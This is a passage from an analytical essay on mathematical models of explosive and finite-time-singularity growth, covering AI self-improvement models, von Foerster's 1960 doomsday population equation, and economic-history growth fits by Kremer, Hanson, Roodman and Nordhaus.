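dV/dt = V + V²,

an exponential term from the people plus a p = 2 term from the machines. At first the machines' term is negligible. Suppose that people working alone would double computer speed every two years. Nearly nine years before the singularity, computers are only 5 percent faster than the old trend implies, and about three years before it they are 58 percent faster. Someone watching only the trend would get little warning.

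Moravec doubted his starting assumption that discoveries multiply one another's effects. This holds only if they are independent, and many new discoveries make older ones obsolete. He therefore tried weaker links between knowledge and speed. The model still produced a singularity when speed grew as the square of knowledge, but not when speed was proportional to knowledge.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had published a similar model earlier, with money in it. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, begins at the point where machines can do the work of human computer scientists. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, x the computing power that a dollar buys, and s the yearly spending on AI computers. Both c and x start at 1. Then

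dc/dt = s·x and dx/dt = a·c·x.

Spending buys machines at the current price, and the price falls faster as the community grows. The constant a is 0.173, which makes computing power per dollar double every four years if the community stays at its starting size. Together the equations give

dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + s,

and the c² term leads to a finite-time singularity. If s is 1, one year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, and Solomonoff puts the infinity after 4.62 years. For s = 0.1 he gives 11.11 years, and for s = 0.01, 21.51. (An exact solution gives about a tenth of a year less in each case.) Cutting the budget a hundredfold delays the infinity less than fivefold, because falling prices do so much of the work.

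Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that date. He expected s to be about 0.1 and thought the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years. But in his equation, the community reaches a hundred times its starting size only about six weeks before the infinity, so even this cautious prediction depends on the model staying accurate almost until that date.

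A more recent model switches from one growth law to another. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, assumes that AI's intelligence, A, grows exponentially while its engineers are human, because their intelligence, I, is constant. Once AI matches human intelligence, it takes over the engineering, so A replaces I and the law changes from dA/dt = kIA to dA/dt = kA². For illustration, the paper measures AI by processor performance, which doubles every 18 months, and sets the human level at 100 times that of machines at the time. On these assumptions, AI reaches the human level in about 10 years, and hyperbolic growth leads to the singularity 2.16 years later, about 12 years from the start.

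Each tenfold error in the estimate of the human level shifts the predicted date by only five years, because exponential growth covers a factor of ten in that time. The date depends more on the exponent p after the switch. If the growth rate at the switch is the same and p is 1.1 instead of 2, the second phase lasts nearly 22 years. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the present trend can't determine this exponent, since exponential growth before the switch is compatible with any law after it. The model becomes testable only if the change is gradual, with AI speeding up the work before it matches its engineers, as in Moravec's version. The model also relies on processor speed, which is a weak measure of intelligence.

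### Why the length of each round matters

All of these equations treat feedback as instantaneous. In reality, an improved AI system speeds up research only after engineers have built, tested and deployed it. If the law with p = 2 and k = 0.1 is applied once a year, A becomes A + 0.1A² at the end of each year. In year 10, when the continuous curve becomes infinite, A has reached only 6.1. It passes 16,000 in year 15 and 26 million in year 16. No rule of this kind can produce a singularity if its rounds have a fixed length, because only finitely many rounds occur before any date and each adds a finite amount.

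Bellina and colleagues make the same point about models in which new inventions combine existing ones. Three inventions can form seven combinations, counting each invention alone as one, and M inventions can form 2^M − 1. If the rate of invention is proportional to the number of combinations, the number of inventions reaches infinity at a finite date in the continuous equation, but the step-by-step version continues past that date. They conclude that the singularity in such models comes from treating discrete steps as a continuous flow.

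That conclusion holds for steps of fixed length. Ord lets the length vary and calls it the generation time, the time one trip round the feedback loop takes. Write Tₙ for the length of round n and ΔAₙ for the improvement it brings. The theorem about repeated improvements mentioned earlier, which Ord calls the Singularity Theorem, is that A has a finite-time singularity if and only if

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite total (the Zeno condition), and
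- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit (the boundlessness condition).

The Zeno condition allows infinitely many rounds to fit before some date, and the boundlessness condition ensures that those rounds take A past every level. Satisfying one condition by a wide margin cannot make up for failing the other, as two of Ord's examples show.

In one of them, the rounds last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after four rounds, just over two years in, it has 620 digits. But the round lengths have no finite total, so there is no singularity. In the other, round n lasts 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. These lengths add up to about 100.6 years, so A becomes infinite then, although after 100 years it is only a little above 500. The processes differ in whether they have a singularity because their round lengths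 are 1/n and 1/n^1.01, and the huge difference in improvement per round has no effect.

Ord reduces Solomonoff's model to the series that Chalmers used, in which each round doubles the speed of the AI researchers and so halves the length of the next:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years.

Now suppose that each round takes at least three months, because factories need time to make chips or training runs need time to finish. The table shows the computers' speed, as a multiple of their starting speed, with and without this minimum.

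| Years from start | No floor | Floor of three months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | | 512 |
| 6 | | 8,192 |
| 10 | | about 540 million |

Up to year 3.75 the two columns agree exactly. After that, the version with a floor grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 a year. The floor removes the singularity but leaves growth far faster than anything in economic history. It also shows that Ord's theorem involves a physical claim, which engineers can examine by asking how short each stage of building an AI system could become.

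A continuous equation can also include a delay. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), a gain in capability speeds up research only after a development cycle of length τ. The model defines a reproduction number, R, like the one epidemiologists use for infections, as the ratio of how much a small gain raises later research productivity to how much harder it makes the next gains. The effects of a small gain grow from cycle to cycle if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. However much effort goes into research, these effects can grow no faster than a rate of (ln R)/τ, or a factor of R per cycle. With R = 1.5 and a cycle of one year, they grow by at most 50 percent a year. Halving the cycle raises the limit to 125 percent.

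In Burtsev's simplest version, more staff or more chips speed up progress without changing R, because the harder problems also arrive sooner. Fast growth therefore doesn't prove self-amplification, and a loop that has just passed R = 1 may amplify too slowly for anyone to notice. R can also fall back below 1. In Burtsev's reference scenario, capability x runs from 0 to a limit of 1, and further progress gets harder in proportion to 2/(1 − x). Under those assumptions, a loop with a constant gain of 4 starts at R = 2 and drops below 1 once x passes 0.5.

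Measuring R at a single company can also mislead. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's published methods and tools. Together they have an R of 1.2, although neither would amplify its gains alone.

### Why 10, 20 and 30 percent are not enough

Suppose a measure of AI capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. Under the power law, this acceleration must be hyperbolic. But if the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure follows roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which eventually exceeds every exponential but is finite at every date.

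Hyperbolic growth is simple to check for, because one divided by the growth rate falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t*. If the three figures are the rates at moments a month apart, 10, 20 and 30 percent give values of 10, 5 and 3.3. If the rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, the next two values are 2.5 and 2, so the decline slows instead of following a straight line. A hyperbola fitted to the first two rates would become infinite at the time of the third, when the actual rate was 30 percent.

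Failing this check rules out a hyperbola over those months, but not a singularity. As Ord stresses, the blow-up condition depends on how f behaves at every higher level of A, and slow growth can be followed by faster growth later. The Zeno condition likewise concerns all future rounds. Without an assumption about the form of the law, no finite set of measurements can confirm or exclude a singularity. Ord counts a growth exponent above 1 over some range as limited evidence for a singularity, and recommends that AI companies report their generation times.

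Measurements therefore cannot test the literal claim that growth is heading for infinity, but they can test a claim about a finite range. For example, someone could predict that p will lie between 1.2 and 1.5 while AI software efficiency rises a thousandfold on fixed hardware, and measurements could contradict that. The predicted range needs to be some distance from the borderline at p = 1, because an estimate of 1.05 with an error of 0.1 either way would be consistent with p above or below 1.

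### Ceilings, floors and the phases of an explosion

The simplest limit is a ceiling on the level of A. One can add it to any growth law by subtracting a term that starts small and eventually equals the growth term, as in the logistic equation. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including what a neural network can do with a given amount of computing, what silicon chips can do, and what the available training data contain. An explosion might stop at any of these, far below the limits of intelligence itself. Sandberg notes that the volume within reach in space grows at most as the cube of time, so expansion into space would not restore fast growth for long.

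Other limits apply to speed. A maximum yearly gain would make growth linear, and a maximum percentage gain would make it exponential. Ord thinks a minimum generation time is especially likely. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, while improving how companies train a model takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives it tasks and tools, in seconds. But a loop that changes only the scaffold would soon run out of improvements, so the shortest loop does not determine the overall rate of progress.

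If each round also yields roughly the same percentage improvement, Ord expects an explosion to go through phases. Growth is exponential at first, while human researchers do the work. As AI takes over, generation times fall and the growth rate rises, making growth faster than exponential. Once generation times reach their floor, the growth rate settles at a new, much higher level and growth is exponential again. Finally, A approaches its ceiling and growth slows, giving the curve an S shape. A test for a rising growth rate could therefore succeed only while generation times were still falling. Measurements started later could show steady exponential growth even though the explosion was still under way.

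Some economists have tried to exclude infinities in advance. Sandberg quotes two conditions on the growth of knowledge, that it must not become infinite at a finite date and must not have been zero at a finite date in the past. Only p = 1 satisfies both, because knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date if p is above 1 and was zero at a finite past date if p is below 1. With p = 0.5, k = 0.1 and A₀ = 1, for example, there would have been no knowledge 20 years ago. Sandberg objects that nobody should expect such a simplified model to hold for all time. Newton's law of gravity gives an infinite force between two points at zero distance, and astronomers still use it to predict the orbits of planets. He judges a growth model by how well it fits the past and present, not by what it does at its final date.

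A hyperbola can describe growth accurately over a wide range even if growth eventually reaches a ceiling. With p = 2 and k = 0.1 again, the uncapped curve becomes infinite in year 10. Multiplying the growth rate by 1 − A/K adds a ceiling at K. If K is a million times the starting level, the capped curve reaches half its ceiling about an hour after the uncapped curve becomes infinite. If K is only 100 times the starting level, it reaches half its ceiling about three months after that date. Growth never becomes infinite in either capped case, but the date of the singularity is a good estimate of when rapid growth runs into its limit. This fits the view of Johansen and Sornette, whom Sandberg quotes, that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

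Bellina and colleagues disagree, arguing that the date has practically no connection with any slowdown because the equation that produces it contains no limits. Which view is right depends on which limit takes effect first. The date is informative if that limit is a ceiling on the level of A, but not if it is a floor on the generation time. In the example with rounds of at least three months, computers in year 4 are 32 times as fast as at the start and continue to double every three months.

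## Fitting growth laws to population and economic history

Researchers applied growth laws like these to human population and economic output long before they applied them to AI. Some of the forecasts are now old enough to test out of sample, meaning against data that wasn't used to fit the model. The most famous forecast gave a date that passed in November 2026.

### The doomsday equation

In *Doomsday* (1960), Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s. The curve reaches infinity on 13 November 2026.

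Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle, and this assumption leads to the logistic curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate. People can form coalitions until the whole population acts like one player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition deals with hazards better. They therefore assumed that the growth rate rises with the number of people, N:

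(dN/dt) / N = a₀N^(1/k),

where a₀ and k are constants. This is the power law from the previous section with a growth exponent p of 1 + 1/k. The best fit had k = 0.990, so p was about 2.01, and the solution was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.990,

where t is the calendar year. The typical error was 7 percent, and the final date was uncertain by 5.5 years either way. Each doubling takes about half of the time left before that date. (The paper prints 0.445 of the time left, but its own formula gives 0.50.)

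The paper describes the forecast as a modest extrapolation, only 4 percent beyond the last observation, because it adds 68 years to 1,958. But years are a poor measure of how far a hyperbola has been extrapolated, because on the fitted curve population doubled fewer than five times in those 1,958 years and would double infinitely many times in the next 68.

Demographers objected at once, and some pointed out that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", according to a *Science* news story excerpted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). The forecast did fail, but later than Dorn expected.

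### Thirty years of apparent success

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates. It also includes a simple alternative, exponential growth from 1960 at 1.9 percent a year, which is roughly the growth rate in the 1950s according to modern estimates. All figures are in billions.

| Year | Von Foerster's formula | Exponential at 1.9% | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
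| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 9.4 | 7.9 |

*Science* published two follow-ups to the forecast while it still seemed to be working, James Serrin's *Is Doomsday on Target?* in 1975 and Umpleby's *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* in 1987. Umpleby lists both in *Papers on World Population*. Population was above the formula's prediction by about 13 percent in 1975 and 8 percent in 1987.

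These results were less impressive than they seemed. Between 1960 and 1987, population grew by a factor of about 1.7, as both the hyperbola and the exponential predicted. A forecaster who assumed a constant growth rate would have passed the same test, so it was not severe in Mayo's sense. The two curves diverged enough to tell apart only later, when the exponential was much closer to the actual population, although it was also too high.

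Growth rates would have revealed the problem sooner. The formula requires a growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which is 1.9 percent in 1975, 2.5 percent in 1987 and 3.7 percent in 2000. Actual growth was about 1.8 percent in both 1975 and 1987 and about 1.3 percent in 2000. So in 1987, when population was still above the formula's prediction, its growth rate was already well below the required rate. A quantity can stay above its predicted level for years after the growth law has failed, which also matters for anyone tracking a measure of AI progress.

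The curves crossed in about 1994. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of schedule at that point, halfway to the final date, but that by 2010 the added data no longer supported the model. Moving the final date to 2032, the late end of the stated margin of error, doesn't remove the discrepancy. With the other constants unchanged, the formula is still compatible with the population of 2000, but it gives 8.3 billion for 2010, well above the actual 7.0 billion.

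In 2026, the predicted year, the world had about 8.3 billion people. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about falling birth rates instead. The growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, soon after the prediction was published. Sandberg quotes Johansen and Sornette as saying that a singularity foreshadows a change of regime, but this holds only loosely here, because the change came about sixty years before the predicted date.

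### Whether the authors meant it

The exact day was partly a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The New York Times reported in 1960 that von Foerster had looked for a suitable date near the middle of the uncertain range and found a Friday the thirteenth. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, David Roodman (2020) guesses that von Foerster and his coauthors chose the date first and then fitted the other constants, because fixing the date makes the calculation much easier to do by hand.

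There is more disagreement about the forecast itself. In October 2026 the economist Javier Birchenall wrote in *Science* that the equation's failure was a "cautionary tale" about extrapolating from exceptional circumstances. Rocha (2026) replied in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that Birchenall had missed the joke. Rocha had discussed the paper with von Foerster, a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems. According to Rocha, von Foerster wanted to show that extrapolation fails when a system can adapt, and to urge people to limit population before nature did.

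The paper supports part of this reading. It proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time. But von Foerster also defended the forecast in earnest against critics. The historian Alan MacEachern, who examined von Foerster's papers, found that von Foerster once wrote a withering reply to a letter in *Science* and had to revise it hurriedly when he learned the letter was a joke. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern (2026) concludes that von Foerster's intentions remain partly unknown.

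Whether the forecast can be tested depends more on its wording than on its intention. The paper's subtitle says that population will reach infinity on the stated date only if it keeps growing as it has for the previous two thousand years. No event in 2026 could refute that conditional claim, because it only states what the formula implies. But the paper also says that the date can be predicted to within about ten years, and it expresses "considerable confidence" that technology will keep up with population for at least three more generations. The first prediction failed. The second, which concerns food and technology rather than population size, has done well so far.

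### What the failure refuted

The later data clearly refute the curve as a description of population after the 1990s, but they are much weaker evidence against the mechanism. Von Foerster proposed that people who communicate can overcome hazards together, and larger populations may well have continued to do this. Growth slowed because people had fewer children, not because of famine. According to the United Nations figures that Roodman cites, average births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

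The equation fails because of an auxiliary assumption. It uses a single number for both a population's living standard and its growth rate, so people who live better must also multiply faster. That fitted most of history reasonably well, when better conditions meant that more children survived, but it stopped being true once prosperous people chose smaller families. Cohen is right that von Foerster's equation does not allow for this choice. Von Foerster and his coauthors did consider smaller families in their discussion section, but expected them to require laws or taxes. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that the birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, which is almost exactly the cut the paper called for.

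A model can also absorb this failure after the fact. In *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model* (2025), Zaccone and Trachenko use the equation

dy/dt = (y/τ)e^(Ky),

where y is population and τ sets the pace. If K is positive, growth speeds up and reaches infinity at a finite date. If K is negative, growth slows. Their best fits have K at 0.072 before about 1970 and −0.032 after it. The equation describes 12,000 years of history well, but only because K may take a new value in each period. It gives no rule for when K will change, so it could not have predicted the turn in 1970 and cannot predict the next one. The paper also warns that population could halve by 2064. That result assumes that the Earth can support only two billion people and that this limit takes effect at once.

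The same distinction applies to an intelligence explosion, which requires both that researchers produce more progress and that progress produce more researchers. In human history, progress stopped leading to more people, though more people may still lead to more progress.

### Kremer's version

The economist Michael Kremer described this loop in economic terms in 1993, in work that Roodman discusses in detail. More people have more ideas, and one person's invention can benefit everyone. For most of history, extra output supported more people instead of making each person richer, so population rose with technology. A larger population should therefore grow at a faster rate.

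Kremer assembled a population series going back a million years and compared the growth rate between each pair of dates with the population at the start. If the growth rate is proportional to N^B, where N is population, the growth exponent p is 1 + B. Two versions of Kremer's estimate put B at 1.03 and 1.22, and von Foerster's fit implies a B of 1.01. This agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent datasets would be, because both fits describe the same history from overlapping estimates.

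Kremer's main data ended in 1960, just before fertility fell around the world. If the growth rate had stayed proportional to population, it would have risen about 2.6-fold by 2020, but it fell by about half. Kremer, writing three decades after 1960, allowed for the slowdown in a fuller version of the model. The later data therefore refute only the simple rule, which Kremer did not expect to hold for modern societies.

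Kremer also tested the mechanism without using the world curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the regions that began with more people should have advanced further by the time they met again around 1500. The four regions did rank in that order, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Kremer knew the outcome beforehand and the regions differed in many ways besides population, so the result is suggestive at best, but it directly addresses the link from people to ideas.

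### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) describes the same history differently, as a series of exponential phases in world output. In each phase, a new way of life grows much faster than the last and eventually becomes dominant. The May 2000 version uses 54 estimates of world output since two million BC and combines three phases with a formula that lets each transition be sudden or gradual.

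| Phase | Doubling time | When it became the larger part |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | Two million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson's model has an average error of 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But Hanson's model has eight adjustable constants to the hyperbola's three, so we would expect it to fit more closely.

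Output doubled roughly 240 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and roughly 150 times as fast under industry as under farming. If the next phase brings a similar jump, world output will double every one to two weeks. Hanson called this a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but it is precise because there are so few earlier jumps to average. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he expected a doubling time of between one month and four years, beginning within about fifty years. The abstract of his later version gives the doubling time in days.

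The dates are even less precise. If the industrial phase lasts for as many doublings as one of the two phases before it, the preferred model puts its end in 1976 or 1996, both already past when Hanson made the calculation. A simpler model, a sum of four exponentials, gives dates from 1963 to 2162, a range too wide for any observation so far to refute.

The industrial phase does allow an out-of-sample test. With Hanson's fitted constants, his preferred model implied that world output would grow by about 5 percent a year between 2000 and 2020 and double in roughly 13 years. In Roodman's series, the doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. The acceleration that the model implied did not happen. The simpler model came closer, but its doubling time of 15 years was also too short. Neither result is evidence against a future phase of faster growth, because in Hanson's account a new phase begins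 as a small part of the economy and barely affects total output until it has grown.

### Roodman's random histories

Roodman wrote the most careful statistical treatment, for the Open Philanthropy Project. Earlier models drew a smooth curve and treated every departure from it as a separate error. Real disturbances have lasting effects. A plague that delays an invention by a century changes the growth of every century after it. Roodman therefore adds a random shock at every moment and lets it carry forward:

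growth rate of output = sY^B + δ + random shock.

Y is world output, s sets the strength of the feedback, and δ allows for decay, such as lost knowledge. Any B above zero makes the growth exponent greater than 1, which leads to a finite-time singularity, although bad luck may prevent a particular history from reaching it. The model gives a probability distribution for output at any future date, so it can be used to calculate how surprising an observation is.

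Fitting the model to output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 gives B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so the growth exponent p is 1.55. This is lower than von Foerster's exponent but far above 1, the value for exponential growth. In half of the simulated futures, output becomes infinite by 2047. The probability that it never does is about 10^−69, but that figure assumes that the model is exactly right, and Roodman does not take it literally. A real economy runs on a limited supply of energy, and if the model includes natural resources that production uses up, explosive growth can turn into a collapse. Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable over the long run than its steady recent growth suggests.

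The projected date depends on the data:

| Data | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|
| World output, 10,000 BCE to 2019 (Roodman's preferred series) | 2047 |
| The same series, ending in 2000 | 2031 |
| An alternative series by the economist Bradford De Long, ending in 2000 | 2022 |
| World output, one million BCE to 2019, with yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| World population, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2175 |

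In the first two rows, adding data from the 19 years after 2000 postponed the median date by 16 years. If the model had been right and the world had had average luck, the new data should have left the date roughly unchanged. The model fails outright when fitted to income per person, because the typical simulated history starting from 10,000 BCE reaches infinity by 6600 BCE.

Roodman checks the model in two ways, and the difference between the results shows why out-of-sample tests matter. Roodman first fits the model to all the data and compares it with the same data. The fit seems excellent, with most observations between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the predicted range. Roodman then predicts each observation from earlier ones alone. In this test, output falls high in the predicted range during the first century of the Industrial Revolution and low since 1960. With data only up to 1700,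 for example, the model gives a probability of about 0.1 to output as high as that of 1820. One such surprise would not be enough to reject the model, but a run of high values followed by a run of low ones is more serious because the shocks are supposed to be independent.

Roodman accepts that the model leaves much out but replies that steady growth is also hard to explain. In standard economic models, growth stays constant only if the modeller assumes that some input, such as population or technology, grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. When output helps to determine every input, growth usually speeds up or collapses. This is a fair point about theory, but it does not make the forecast fit the data. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-term trend.

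### How much of the early data is guesswork

All these models rely on estimates for periods when nobody collected data. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel found that Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to derive from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

Scholars have often copied or adjusted earlier population estimates, so agreement among estimates is little evidence that they are accurate. Roodman notes that published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30 percent. Yet Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* reports that serious estimates differ by a factor of three for the Roman Empire under Augustus and by a factor of twenty for the Americas in 1492. One of Hanson's two prehistoric figures is half a million people at about 750,000 BC. Roodman checked the source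 and found that its assumptions about area and density give 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to the source's author, the author readily assumed the paper contained a mistake.

Some of the figures also depend on assumptions about growth. De Long had population estimates for early times but no income estimates, so he inferred income from the rate of population growth, using the relationship between the two observed from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War. Roodman instead assumed that income rose along with population between the dates for which estimates exist. A curve fitted to such a series partly reflects the assumptions used to compile it.

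Changing one population estimate can reverse the conclusion. Kremer used world population estimates of about 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. The table shows how the result changes if the true population in AD 1 was 50% higher.

| Population in AD 1 | Yearly growth, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Yearly growth, AD 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 0.037% | 0.061% |
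| 255 million | 0.042% | 0.034% |

Growth accelerated if the world population was 170 million but slowed if it was 255 million, so the sources disagree by enough to change the conclusion. Von Foerster's formula gives only about 95 million for the same date.

Garfinkel concludes that growth certainly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this rise continued an older hyperbolic trend. A single jump fits the evidence at least as well. He also examined archaeological series that economists had not used before and found that the best-grounded ones weakly conflict with the hyperbola. Nielsen (2016), in *Mathematical analysis of historical income per capita distributions*, argues instead that income per person rose smoothly in every region, with no stagnation and no later takeoff. But the economist Angus Maddison's widely used estimates of world output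 include only five dates before 1820, so fitting a smooth curve to them cannot rule out a jump between those dates.

### The replies to Garfinkel

In a reply to Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are probably too poor to use. But he argued that discarding them also removes some of the evidence against continuous acceleration, because growth in that period was slower than the hyperbola implies. The data after 1500 are much better, and in that period the growth rate kept rising for centuries instead of jumping from one steady rate to another. A model with three separate exponentials also has more constants to adjust, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong.

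Christiano is right about the extra constants, and this weakens Hanson's model in particular. His point about the data after 1500 is weaker against Garfinkel, who describes one transition spread over several centuries. Such a gradual transition would look much like a hyperbola while it lasted. The two accounts differ over what came before the transition and what comes after, and the earlier data are too poor to decide between them. The later data favour the single transition, since the growth of world output stopped accelerating in the second half of the twentieth century.

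Roodman made two objections in a reply under the same post. First, Garfinkel had defined the hypothesis as a growth rate roughly proportional to the size of the economy (B = 1), but any B above zero leads to a finite-time singularity, and Roodman's own estimate is 0.55. Evidence against B = 1 may therefore refute Kremer's hypothesis without refuting a singularity. Second, the claim that growth "tended to be roughly proportional" to output doesn't specify how large the departures may be, so no data can contradict it. A testable version has to describe the random errors as well as the curve. Both objections are sound, and the second applies to nearly everyone who has fitted a growth curve to historical data, including some of the hyperbola's supporters.

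Roodman also conceded that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes. He pointed out that this need not rule out a singularity, because Hanson's phases, each far faster than the last, could arrive at ever shorter intervals. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* argues similarly that if history were a series of distinct phases, the case for explosive growth this century would weaken somewhat but still stand.

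This reply defends the forecast, but if smooth acceleration and sudden jumps both point towards an explosion, finding out which happened cannot test whether an explosion is coming. Hanson's pattern rests on two jumps, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, and nobody has shown that they had the same kind of cause. *Cold Takes* relies mainly on economic theory instead. Technology that could copy minds or automate research would let extra output produce extra researchers again, as it did before people began to have fewer children.

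## Looking for early signs in economic data

Growth curves fitted to thousands of years of output are a crude guide to the next few decades. A model of how machines enter the economy can be tested more directly, because it also predicts smaller changes that should already be under way. For example, if growth is going to explode, the owners of machines should be receiving a rising share of national income. Government statisticians measure this share every year, so researchers can compare the prediction with data without waiting until 2045.

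The best-known tests of this kind are in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017). William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, circulated a first draft in 2015, revised it in 2017 and published it in a journal in 2021.

### Why the result depends on substitution

The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014, but overall economic growth did not rise sharply. Nordhaus argues that this is because production also needs labour, energy and materials. The effect of cheap information on growth therefore depends on how easily information can replace these inputs.

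Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose that information becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour. If firms then use 1.25 percent more information per worker, the elasticity is 1.25, and spending on information rises relative to wages. If they use only 0.5 percent more, the elasticity is 0.5, and spending on information falls relative to wages.

Take an economy with two inputs, information capital X and labour L. A standard formula for its output is

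Y = [½X^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. The table holds labour at 1 and increases information capital.

| Information capital | Output if σ = 0.5 | Information's share of income | Output if σ = 2 | Information's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 9% | 4.3 | 76% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% | 30 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 0.1% | 266 | 97% |
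| 1 million | just under 2 | 0.0001% | 250,500 | 99.9% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a millionfold increase in information capital does not quite double output, because labour becomes the bottleneck. With an elasticity of 2, output eventually grows almost in proportion to information capital.

Nordhaus adds saving to this picture. People save a fixed share of output and spend it on information capital, whose quality improves at a constant rate h. If the elasticity is above 1, labour eventually hardly matters, and the growth rate of output approaches

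h + g₀e^(ht),

where g₀ is the rate at which the stock of machines is growing at the start of this phase. If h is 10 percent and g₀ is 5 percent, output grows by 15 percent a year at first, 24 percent after ten years and 47 percent after twenty. In Nordhaus's own simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25, growth stays moderate for decades and "goes off the charts after about 70 years". Wages soar too, although workers' share of income shrinks towards zero. If the elasticity is exactly 1, growth settles at a constant rate, and if it is below 1, output per person eventually stops growing.

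Nordhaus calls this growth unbounded, but output stays finite at every date. The equation is the one behind Kurzweil's double exponential, with improving machines in place of the growing budget. The machines improve at the same rate whatever happens in the economy. In this model machines replace workers but do not design better machines, so Good's feedback loop is missing. The tests therefore cover one route to a Singularity, the substitution of capital for labour. Nordhaus gives that route a usable threshold by counting growth of more than 20 percent a year as a Singularity.

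### The seven tests

Readers have counted the tests differently. The 2017 revision announces five tests of production, then adds a sixth and a separate test of consumer demand, for a total of seven. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, lists six, though a commenter there counts seven. The summary's list includes wages and the price of capital but leaves out the elasticity and measurement errors.

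| Test | What a coming Singularity predicts | American data | Result | When growth would pass 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer demand | Spending shifts towards goods whose relative prices fall fastest | Spending shifted slightly away from them between 1929 and 2012 | Negative | No date |
| 1. Elasticity of substitution | Above 1 between capital and labour | Estimates from about 0.5 to 1.3 | Ambiguous | No date |
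| 2. Productivity | Growth speeds up | Growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative | No date |
| 3. Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive | About 2100 |
| 4. Capital per unit of output | Rises ever faster | Fell by 0.5% a year in 1960–1990, 1.2% in the 1990s and 0.2% in 2000–2012 | Negative | No date |
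| 5. Information's share of the capital stock | Rises towards 100% | Up from 4.6% in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012 | Positive | More than 100 years away |
| 6. Hidden productivity gains | Industries that use computers show a surge in productivity | No general surge between 1987 and 2014 | Negative | No date |

The demand test is the least important, because even a clear pass would not imply a Singularity. If people spent all their money on the fastest-improving goods, total consumption would grow only as fast as the output of those goods. The verdict on this test is also uncertain, because spending shifted towards goods with falling prices between 1990 and 2013, but the effect was too weak to distinguish from chance.

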